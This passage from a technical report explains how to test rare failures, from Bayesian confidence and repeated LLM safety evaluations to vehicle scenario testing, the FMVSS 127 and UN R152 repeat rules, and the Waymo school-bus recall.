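Developers can therefore learn about ordinary crashes long before they can learn about deaths. A low crash rate is encouraging, but it does not show that the death rate is low, because fatal crashes may have different causes. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might no longer match them at the end.

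### Adding what testers knew beforehand

The mileage calculation uses only the distance a car has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in it before it reaches the road. The writer and colleagues had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much that confidence increases with driving.

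Conservative Bayesian inference lets testers do this without specifying a complete prior, which few could defend. Instead, they make one limited statement, such as that design reviews, simulation and experience with similar systems make them 90% sure the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim the testers want to make.

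Suppose they want to claim a failure rate of at most 1%. In the least favourable prior, the 90% sits exactly at 0.1%, the worst rate that the statement allows. The other 10% sits just above 1%, because among the systems that would make the claim false, those are the most likely to pass every run. Let θ be the initial confidence (0.9), ε the rate it refers to (0.001) and b the rate in the claim (0.01). After n runs without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

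θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ].

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean runs for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

With an initial confidence of 50%, the testers need more runs than the 299 required by the ordinary calculation. However, the Bayesian result is the probability that the rate is at most 1%, given the prior statement, which a confidence bound does not provide.

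Clean runs may not increase confidence in a stricter claim. If the testers want to become more than 90% sure of the 0.1% rate itself, the least favourable prior puts the other 10% of the probability just above 0.1%. No number of clean runs can then distinguish the two cases, so confidence stays at 90%. To raise it, the testers would have to specify more of the prior, for example that they are 50% sure the rate is below 0.01%.

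The method assumes that the runs are independent, that they represent actual use and that the system does not change. It is conservative about the shape of the prior but uses the initial confidence as given. If experts say 90% when the evidence justifies 70%, the testers will stop after 83 runs instead of the 232 they need. The initial confidence must also come from evidence other than the runs, or the same passes will count twice.

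A good development record is often weak evidence that the next system will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had produced a sufficiently reliable system every time so far. With a uniform prior, five successes in five projects give the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, which only modestly supports a claim of extreme reliability. They concluded that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

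### Failures that five runs missed

A test can measure the overall failure rate well and still miss most of the inputs that sometimes fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) showed this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They ran each prompt five times on two small models, and then 150 times in a separate series.

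| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in the 5-run series | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in the 150-run series | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra runs hardly changed the share of unsafe responses, because that share is an average. But the number of prompts with at least one failure can only grow as a series of runs gets longer. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78% chance in 150. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed in all five runs, 790 produced a failure in the longer series.

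Even after 150 runs without a failure, the upper bound on a single prompt's failure rate is still 2%. Seven prompts that Qwen had failed in the short series produced no failures in the long one. The figure of 1,554 therefore leaves out some prompts that can fail, and a longer series would probably have found more.

The judge model's errors also affect the count. Its labels matched one author's on 80% of 200 responses, and that author considered about a fifth of the responses it marked as failures safe. A longer series gives the judge more chances to flag a safe answer, so some of Qwen's 790 newly found prompts may be false alarms.

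Broadwater and Broadwater then used the five-run results to train a program to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts, and ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25% of the later failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% expected by chance. A simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. The study tested two small models on one benchmark, but the result suggests that failures too rare to appear in five runs still cluster around recognisable kinds of request. Most of the later failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank is poor evidence that a prompt is safe.

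### Drawing more runs where failures are likely

If failures cluster, testers can aim their runs at the clusters and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of a system's inputs contain a date in an unusual format. The system fails on 20% of these inputs and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%. A thousand random runs will produce two failures on average, with a 14% chance of none. If the testers instead draw half the runs from inputs with the unusual date format, they will see about a hundred failures.

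The raw failure rate in that test is 10%, which is far too high, because the testers saw unusual dates 50 times as often as users would. They correct for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = how often the input occurs in use / how often it occurs in the test.

For an input with an unusual date, the weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A hundred failures therefore count as two, which in a thousand runs gives 0.2%, the correct rate. The standard error drops from 0.14 percentage points to 0.02. Random sampling would need about 55,000 runs to match that precision.

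This example assumes that the testers already know about the dates. The cross-entropy method finds such patterns automatically. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used it in their May 2026 study of simple arithmetic problems, with about 100,000 versions of each problem. They counted a version as a failure when most of a model's answers to it were wrong.

The method starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability and collecting the versions that fail. It gives these failures importance weights so that values it has oversampled do not count too much. It calculates the weighted share of failures that contain each value and moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. It then repeats the process with a new sample, ten times in all.

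In the problem about coloured balls, the fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible values, so it starts with a probability of about 3%. If 82% of the failures in every round contain it, its probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten. Kim and colleagues then mix the learned probabilities with the original ones, so that 10% to 50% of the final sampling still follows ordinary conditions. They use the weights again to estimate the overall failure rate.

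Failures were similarly concentrated in two other pairs of model and problem. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1. The model often converted a cup into teaspoons, although the question did not call for it. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions with a field size of 35, and one recurring mistake was miscalculating 35 × 43.

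In the fruit problem, targeting reached a given precision with up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling when the majority of 16 answers decided each run. In the same setting with a majority of four answers, the factor was only 1.06, because chance errors spread the failures over more versions. The highest factor was about 17 for Qwen and below 7 for gpt-oss-20b-low. Each run behind the factor of 156 required 16 answers, so that factor does not apply to tests that judge single answers.

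Kim and colleagues then used the method to separate models that ordinary benchmarks would treat as equal. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss-20b-low's was 0.025%. In some other pairings, they saw no failures in a million runs and reported an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 per million, from a two-sided 99% interval. They drew those runs from stored answers to save computing time. These draws contain less information than a million fresh runs, so the bound may be too low.

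### What targeted sampling can miss

Targeting saves runs only if failures are concentrated and the early samples include some of them. Gemini failed 2.6% of the versions of a problem about popcorn, but the failures had no dominant value, so targeting saved almost no runs.

If an early round contains no failures, the cross-entropy method leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged and draws again. This wastes runs but doesn't mislead the testers. They are more likely to be misled when the early rounds find one cluster of failures and miss another.

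Suppose the system that has trouble with unusual dates also fails every time on a second kind of input, which makes up 0.05% of use. The system's true failure rate is then 0.25%. In a test of a thousand runs, there is a 78% chance that none of the 500 runs without unusual dates includes the second kind of input. If none does, the testers would typically report a failure rate of 0.2%, with a narrow 95% interval of about 0.16% to 0.24% that excludes the true rate.

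If testers keep drawing some runs from ordinary conditions, they may discover such a cluster, but even one failure there makes the estimate unstable. A failure on an input without an unusual date has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 failures on inputs with an unusual date, so it would roughly double the estimate. Testers who see one should run more tests on that kind of input, not discard the failure as an outlier.

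Setting the weights also requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs in use. This is simple for arithmetic problems that a program generates from a list, but much harder for a chatbot or a vehicle. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which describes targeted sampling for cars and drones in simulators, lists the distribution of operating conditions and the realism of the simulator among the assumptions behind any resulting bound. If the unusual dates make up 3% of use instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is 0.6%, and additional runs will not correct the estimate of 0.2%.

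### Forecasting from the worst inputs so far

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close each input came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses such measurements to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

For each query in a small test, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model will produce a specified harmful output. They can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular output directly from the model's token probabilities. They turn each p into a score,

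ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and keep the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the top end. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the share that corresponds to one query in 10,000 or 100,000.

For example, suppose that the worst query in a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst in a thousand has one of 0.1%. Then −ln p, where p is the failure probability, falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. Running each of the first thousand queries once would probably produce no failures.

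Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

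A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts must have missed by far more, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

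Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes less compute than judging full answers but is less realistic. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would fail in more than half of its runs.

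The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People trying to break a model change their approach when a query fails, so their later queries may be much more dangerous than forecast. The method also assumes that the worst queries continue the pattern of the ten that define the line. A model that almost always fails on one odd phrase, and almost never on anything similar, could break that pattern without warning, because no query in the small test would have come close to failing.

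## Scenario-based testing and pass rules for vehicles

Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures show why carmakers can't establish a car's safety by driving it around and waiting for crashes. Nearly all the miles would be uneventful. Engineers therefore use scenario-based testing, in which they describe situations where crashes tend to happen and test the car in them, on a track or in a simulator. This covers many dangerous situations in a modest number of runs, but each situation gets only a few repeats, so testers have to decide how many passes are enough.

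### From a described situation to one test

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving that ran from 2016 to 2019, defined scenarios in three steps. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes a single value for every parameter, and only this kind can be run as a test.

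An example of a functional scenario is "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and crosses in front of a car that is driving straight ahead." The table shows an illustrative logical scenario and one concrete test derived from it.

| Parameter | Range | Concrete test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–60 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 5–8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Gap between the van and the side of the car | 0.75–1.5 m | 1 m |
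| Impact point, as a share of the car's width | 25–75% | 50% |

The impact point is the place on the car's front that would hit the pedestrian dummy if the car did not brake. Testers set this point by timing the dummy's movement.

The car's sensors can detect the pedestrian only once she has passed the corner of the van. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, she then walks 1 metre to the line of its nearer side and another 0.9 metres to its middle. At 5 km/h this takes 1.37 seconds. Suppose the software needs 0.5 seconds to recognise her and start braking, and the car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To stop before it reaches her, a car travelling at v metres per second needs

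0.5 + v/(2 × 8) seconds.

At 40 km/h she is in view for 1.19 seconds, so the car stops in time. If the testers move the impact point to 25% of the car's width, the description of the test in words stays the same, but she is in view for only 1.04 seconds and the car hits her.

The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, builds on the same idea. It groups the possible causes of danger into perception (the van hides the pedestrian), traffic (she walks out) and control of the vehicle (the road is slippery). It also separates crashes that a competent and careful driver could have prevented from the rest.

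UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model of such a driver to judge dangerous lane changes by other vehicles. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. At 40 km/h, this driver would need about 2.2 seconds to stop for the pedestrian and would hit her in both tests, so by this standard neither crash would count against the car. A regulator may still require the car to avoid them, since faster reactions are one of the main reasons for fitting an automatic system.

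### Choosing the values

The simplest way to choose concrete tests is a grid, which combines a few evenly spaced values of each parameter. Results from a grid are easy to compare, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. With five values each, two parameters give 25 tests and five parameters give 3,125.

Testers can also draw the values from recorded traffic, so that common crossings come up more often than rare ones. The share of failures then estimates P for this kind of crossing directly. Most runs will be easy, though, unless testers use importance sampling, which draws more of the dangerous cases and corrects for it afterwards.

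The remaining approach is to search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, an algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation at every step. In the crossing scenario, it might vary the pedestrian's speed and the size of the errors in the car's distance readings. The algorithm is rewarded when the car hits the pedestrian and penalized for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to cause crashes using disturbances that are as likely as possible.

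Suppose one crash requires a sensor error that occurs once in 10,000 crossings, while another requires two independent errors that each occur once in 50. The two errors occur together once in 2,500 crossings, so the search favours the second crash. Engineers get a plausible crash to examine, but the share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate any failure rate on the road, because the algorithm gets better at causing crashes as it runs.

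### A region of failures and an isolated one

For the pedestrian crossing, speed and time in view matter most. Suppose the testers run the car once at each point of a grid, and it behaves as the formula predicts.

| Time in view | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit |
| 1.2 s | stop | stop | stop | hit | hit |
| 1.6 s | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
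| 2.0 s | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| 2.4 s | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The testers already have good evidence of a systematic failure without repeating any test. The seven failures lie together in one corner, and making a test easier never turns a pass into a failure. Only 11 of the 480,700 ways to place seven failures in 25 cells have this property, so if the failures had fallen at random, a pattern this orderly would appear about once in 44,000 maps. Results from neighbouring tests can therefore partly replace repeats, provided the testers have good reason to expect that higher speeds and shorter views make the test harder.

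Repeats are still useful at the edge of the region. At 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds, the car stops with only 6 centimetres to spare, so small differences in the dummy's timing will make the car stop on some runs and hit the dummy on others. A tester who ran only that test might call the failures random, but the map shows that they lie on the boundary of a region where the car always fails.

Suppose the car also hits the dummy at 30 km/h and 2.4 seconds, far from the other failures on the map. If it has a 2% chance of an unexplained lapse on each of the 18 tests it should pass, there is a 30% chance of at least one such failure. The testers should repeat that test and also try similar conditions, such as 28 and 32 km/h.

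If every repeat passes, the failure was probably a lapse, or it depended on something the testers did not record. If every repeat fails and the neighbours pass, the fault is narrow but stable, like the prompts in Google's benchmark that a model always failed while passing near-identical ones. If the neighbours fail too, the grid was too coarse to show the whole failing region. This grid would miss a fault that appeared only between 33 and 37 km/h.

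### Weighting the results by exposure

The car failed 7 of the 25 tests (28%), but that is not its failure rate on the road. Estimating that rate requires weighting each test by how often its case occurs. Suppose recordings of crossings from behind parked vehicles show the distribution below, and a quarter of cars drive at 50 or 60 km/h.

| Time in view | Share of crossings | Share of cars at speeds that fail | Contribution to P |
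|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 1% | 100% | 1 percentage point |
| 1.2 s | 4% | 25% | 1 percentage point |
| 1.6 s | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| 2.4 s or more | 70% | 0% | 0 |

The overall failure rate for this kind of crossing is then 2%. To get failures per kilometre, the testers would multiply it by the number of such crossings per kilometre.

Testers who dismiss the isolated failure because it lies outside the pattern may be ignoring a larger risk than the whole region poses. If 30% of cars drive at 30 km/h, the cell with that failure covers 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% of crossings. A failure probability of only 10% there would add 2.1 percentage points to P, more than doubling it.

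These products assume that speed and time in view are independent. They may not be, because drivers often slow down on streets lined with parked vans. In that case, fewer cars would be travelling fast when a pedestrian appeared at short notice, and the region would contribute less than the table shows.

### Simulation errors and missing scenarios

Testers often produce such maps in a simulator, where a small error can have a large effect. Suppose the simulated car reacts in 0.5 seconds but the real car needs 0.6. The real car will then also hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h with 1.2 seconds in view and at 60 km/h with 1.6 seconds. If 35% of cars drive at 40 km/h and 5% at 60 km/h, the failure rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. Running the simulation more times would not reveal the error.

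Testers can check the simulator by running some of the same concrete tests on a track. Tests near the edge of the failure region are the most informative, because a simulator with the wrong reaction time will still predict the easy passes and clear failures correctly. Testers also need to compare the simulated camera images with real ones, because agreement on braking distances does not show that the images are realistic enough to test recognition.

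A map also cannot contain failures that depend on something nobody made a parameter. The crossing scenario has no parameter for two people walking together, or for traffic cones along the road. Testers can use recorded traffic to put an upper limit on how common such omissions are. If 3,000 randomly chosen recordings of crossings all fit the catalogue of scenarios, then by the rule of three, up to one crossing in a thousand could still fall outside it. This result puts no limit on how often the car would fail in those crossings.

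A test programme also needs scenarios in which braking is the wrong response. A car that braked hard at every shadow would do very well on the crossing map, even though it would cause rear-end collisions elsewhere.

### Why Euro NCAP added robustness tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has tested automatic emergency braking since 2014. It began with simple low-speed rear-end collisions and gradually added pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and turning manoeuvres. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* why the programme then changed its method. Carmakers could tune a system to a narrow set of published tests and score well, even though small, realistic changes made the system perform worse. In this report's terms, the ratings measured p(x) at a few known points, and buyers read them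 as evidence about P.

The programme's laboratories tried variations on two basic tests with four vehicles. In one test, a pedestrian crosses from the far side of the road. The testers added a speed bump, a parked car, roadside cones or a second pedestrian, changed the pedestrian's clothes or gait, and steered the car in a slight wave. For each variation, they recorded whether performance dropped in none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs. The results show both how often a weakness appears and how far it extends.

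Cars that did well in the basic tests mostly still did well under moderate changes. Their performance fell when they had less time to react, for example when a hidden pedestrian's impact point moved to 25% of the car's width, the same change that turned a pass into a collision in the worked example. Some cars also braked much less effectively when the testers added traffic cones or a parked vehicle to an otherwise simple crossing. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position generally reduced performance more than changes in appearance or surroundings, although Palao and colleagues consider it too early to conclude firmly which kind matters more. With only four vehicles tested, the results show that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

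Since January 2026, the ratings have covered a wider range of conditions. The test in which a car ahead brakes used to have four cases, with one combination of speeds, one impact location, two following distances and two rates of braking. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact locations. About 80% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions comes from a standard range of conditions and 10% from a more demanding extended range. The last 10% comes from "robustness layers", which are variations added to the standard tests.

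For layers that affect decisions and control, such as a small change in the target's speed, the carmaker predicts how its car will perform. Euro NCAP then chooses one layer at random for each scenario and checks the prediction on the track. Random selection makes it harder to prepare for particular tests. But if the car performs worse than predicted in a run with the layer, it fails that layer for the whole scenario. A car with a 10% chance of a poor run, whether or not the layer is present, would have a 27% chance over three checks of losing credit for a weakness unrelated to the layer. Running the same test several times with and without the layer would show whether the layer was responsible.

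The assessment of layers that affect perception, such as rain, low sun or an unusual target, relies mostly on the carmaker's own data, and Palao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully independent. They also note that a car with poor robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating, because the layers carry so little weight. Euro NCAP plans to extend the approach in 2029.

### Rules for automated driving

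Self-driving cars must handle whatever they meet on the road, so the rules for them cannot rely on a fixed list of track tests. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving therefore combine a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, drives in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of cars after sale. A simulator can run thousands of crossings that would be too dangerous on a road, track tests can expose errors in the simulator, and monitoring can reveal scenarios missing from the catalogue.

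The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) plans to seek public comment on how to assess automated driving systems, including which driving skills to test. It wants the tests to be objective, practicable and repeatable. Its existing standard for automatic braking has led to a long argument about what a car must do when testers repeat a test.

### The dispute over five passes in seven

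In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. In the track tests, at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy. It must pass every run NHTSA chooses to make, so a single valid failure makes it non-compliant.

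Carmakers petitioned for a rule that would tolerate some failures. They suggested requiring five passes in seven runs, similar to the practice in NHTSA's own rating programme, or three passes in five. Another proposal would have let a car that failed its first run pass if it succeeded in the next three. NHTSA rejected all of these proposals in November 2024 (NHTSA, 2024).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, argued partly from precedent, noting that an older brake standard, FMVSS 135, allows several attempts and that automatic emergency braking is also a braking system. NHTSA replied that the older standard allows them because a human test driver presses the pedal and normally needs three or four stops to achieve the brakes' best performance. Under FMVSS 127, either the car brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal. NHTSA also pointed to its standard for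 electronic stability control, which allows only one run at each combination of steering amplitude and direction.

The Alliance's other main argument was that results vary even without a human driver. It listed cloud cover, dust, the age of the asphalt, tyre and brake wear, headlamp aim and the condition of the dummy. By its figures, road friction falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to 0.92 at 50°C, and such changes can add 2.5 to 3 metres to the stopping distance. That is plausible, because at 100 km/h the change in friction alone adds about 2.6 metres.

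NHTSA answered that repeats would not solve several of these problems. The track surface and headlamp aim stay much the same from run to run, so a car that fails because of them would probably fail all seven runs. The objection is sound, because repeats average out only what changes between them. Similarly, forty runs of one prompt don't show how a model would perform on other prompts. NHTSA added that the test procedure already limits the temperature and the dummy's condition, and excludes rain and fog.

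The moment of braking does vary from run to run, however. The Alliance cited NHTSA's own research on three vehicles, in which it varied by at least 0.15 seconds at speeds between 16 and 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in that time. NHTSA held that carmakers can choose how much margin to build in. If a car brakes with 0.15 seconds to spare on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, it will hit the dummy in about one run in 740. Extra margin works well for cars that fail because they are at the limit of their brakes, but it does much less for a car that occasionally fails to recognise a pedestrian at all.

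The Alliance and NHTSA also drew different conclusions from the same tests. The Alliance pointed out that no car had avoided contact in every pedestrian run at 65 km/h in the dark, and that cars had failed more than a quarter of pedestrian runs even at 16 km/h. NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. The best-performing car it tested had cost less than the market average, although nobody had designed it to meet the standard. In another set of tests, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

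That best car avoided contact in all tests except three of the five runs with a braking lead vehicle, when it hit that vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. It would probably still have failed under a rule requiring five passes in seven runs. If it passes that test 40% of the time, it has a 10% chance of passing at least five of seven runs. Two passes in five runs leave its true pass rate very uncertain, but the result suggests that cars needed improvement and not just a more lenient pass rule.

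### How many runs, and exactly which test

Because FMVSS 127 sets no limit on the number of runs, the Alliance complained that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed. NHTSA replied that it would not treat a failure caused by wear as valid, and that any limit would be arbitrary. This reply addresses worn brakes and tyres but not chance failures. A car with a 1% probability of failing on each run has even odds of failing at least once in 69 runs, even without wear. If NHTSA published the number of runs, carmakers could work out how reliable their cars need to be.

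The Alliance persuaded NHTSA to change a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA had intended a gap of 1 metre between the obstructing vehicle and the side of the moving car, but the permitted errors in the two vehicles' positions could add up and reduce it to 0.75 metres. The Alliance calculated that, for one narrow car, this would cut the time available to detect the pedestrian and start braking from about 0.35 seconds to 0.15. NHTSA confirmed the problem and redefined the tolerances. Without the correction, two laboratories following the same rule could have run tests of very different difficulty and attributed the difference in results to random variation in the car.

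Carmakers also warned that a no-contact rule would make cars brake more often for no reason. NHTSA considered the warnings speculative because nobody had shown that false braking would become more frequent. The standard includes two tests for false braking, but NHTSA admitted that it could not list every situation in which false braking might occur, or repeat enough tests to estimate the rate. It intends to handle such problems through defect investigations and recalls, where it can consider how cars behave in actual use.

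### A later deadline

In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation petitioned a federal appeals court to review both the original rule and the November amendments. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court suspended the case that February at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal, announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, would also clarify the permitted errors in test speed and set out how to check that a car detects faults in its braking system. The announcement mentions no change to the rule on repeats. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

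In 2024 the agency cited rapid progress in the technology as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029, but it now states that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that cars still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. These findings support the Alliance's doubts about the timetable, but they don't show whether a car that passes five runs in seven is safe enough. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

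### Repeats under UN Regulation 152

Many other countries use UN Regulation 152 for automatic braking in cars and vans. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft for consultation, would apply it to new models from November 2027. The regulation's introduction states that cars cannot achieve the required performance in every condition. At higher test speeds, the regulation allows some collisions if the car has slowed enough.

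GlobalAutoRegs' history page for the regulation, *UN Regulation No. 152*, lists a September 2019 presentation in which carmakers and suppliers discussed repeating unsuccessful runs. The UN body responsible for the regulation later adopted amendments on the number of runs and how failures are assessed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020).

Under paragraph 6.10, testers run each test twice. If one of the two runs fails, they may repeat the test once, and the car needs two passes in total. Across the whole programme, failed runs may make up no more than 10% of runs with cars, 10% of runs with pedestrians and 20% of runs with bicycles.

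The regulation also requires the manufacturer and the testing organisation to analyse the cause of every failed run and attach the analysis to the test report. If they cannot trace the failure to a mistake in the set-up, the testers may try other speeds within the car's required range. A failure therefore leads to a search for its cause and extent even when the car passes the repeat, whereas the carmakers' proposed five-of-seven rule would only have counted the passes.

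### What the rules let through

Suppose runs are independent and a car passes each one with probability s. Under five-of-seven, the car must have no failures, one failure or two, so its chance of passing is

s^7 + 7s^6(1 − s) + 21s^5(1 − s)^2.

If a car succeeds on each run with probability s, its chance of passing a single test under the UN rule is s^2 + 2s^2(1 − s), before applying the limit on total failures. The table compares cars of different reliability on one test.

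| Rule | Car passes 50% of runs | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Five of seven | 23% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 50% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Three straight passes after a first failure | 56% | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| UN rule: two of up to three | 50% | 78% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Seven of seven | 0.8% | 8% | 48% | 93% |

Passing five of seven runs is harder than passing a single run for any car that passes less than about 74% of runs, and easier for better cars, so the five-of-seven rule separates good cars from bad ones more reliably. The proposal for three straight passes after a failure lacks this advantage because it gives every car a second chance and never makes the test harder than a single run.

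Even so, five passes in seven runs are weak evidence about how often the car fails. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 66%, compared with 35% after seven passes in seven runs and 95% after one pass in one run.

The effect of a rule also depends on how many tests the car must pass. Suppose there are 20 tests, and the car has the same chance of passing a run in each.

| Rule for each of the 20 tests | Car passes 90% of runs | 99% | 99.9% |
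|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no failures | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Seven runs, no failures | under 0.001% | 24% | 87% |
| Five of seven | 59% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| UN rule, including the 10% limit on failures | 44% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If NHTSA ran each test seven times, a car that passed 99% of runs would fail the programme about three times out of four. This is why the industry objects so strongly to a rule without a fixed number of runs. The rule also puts strong pressure on carmakers to make failures very rare, which is what NHTSA wants.

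The rules differ most in how they treat a car whose failures are scattered across the tests. Two cars could each pass 95% of runs over the 20 tests, one because it has a 5% chance of failing any run and the other because it always fails one test and always passes the rest. Every rule in the table rejects the second car. The first car's chance of passing is 36% with one run per test, 84% under the UN rule and 93% under the five-of-seven rule.

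Like a majority vote over a language model's answers, a repeat rule discounts scattered failures and counts those that recur every time. This is reasonable if the scattered failures come from the track or the dummy. But if they come from the car's software, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van faces the same 5% risk, without the benefit of seven attempts.

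## From road incidents to a defect and a working fix

On the road, unlike on a test track, no tester sets the car's speed or the number of runs, and usually only the encounters that went wrong leave a record. An investigator may have twenty failures on video without knowing whether they came from forty encounters or forty thousand. Investigators cannot estimate p(x) from these incidents because the incidents are not repeats of one test, and they cannot estimate P without data on the uneventful encounters.

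Regulators nevertheless infer defects from them. In one well-documented case, which began in autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, where campaigners had staged their Tesla demonstration a few months earlier.

### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. A local television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA had one incident on record when it opened an investigation on 17 October. Investigators thought earlier incidents were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week,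 according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review footage from its bus cameras. An officer told Fox 7 Austin that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

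Waymo's engineers had noticed the problem too. They found a software cause in October, according to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the district in writing that updates were in place.

Austin ISD replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district reported 1.5 violations a week, with five since Waymo's letter, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and would file a recall.

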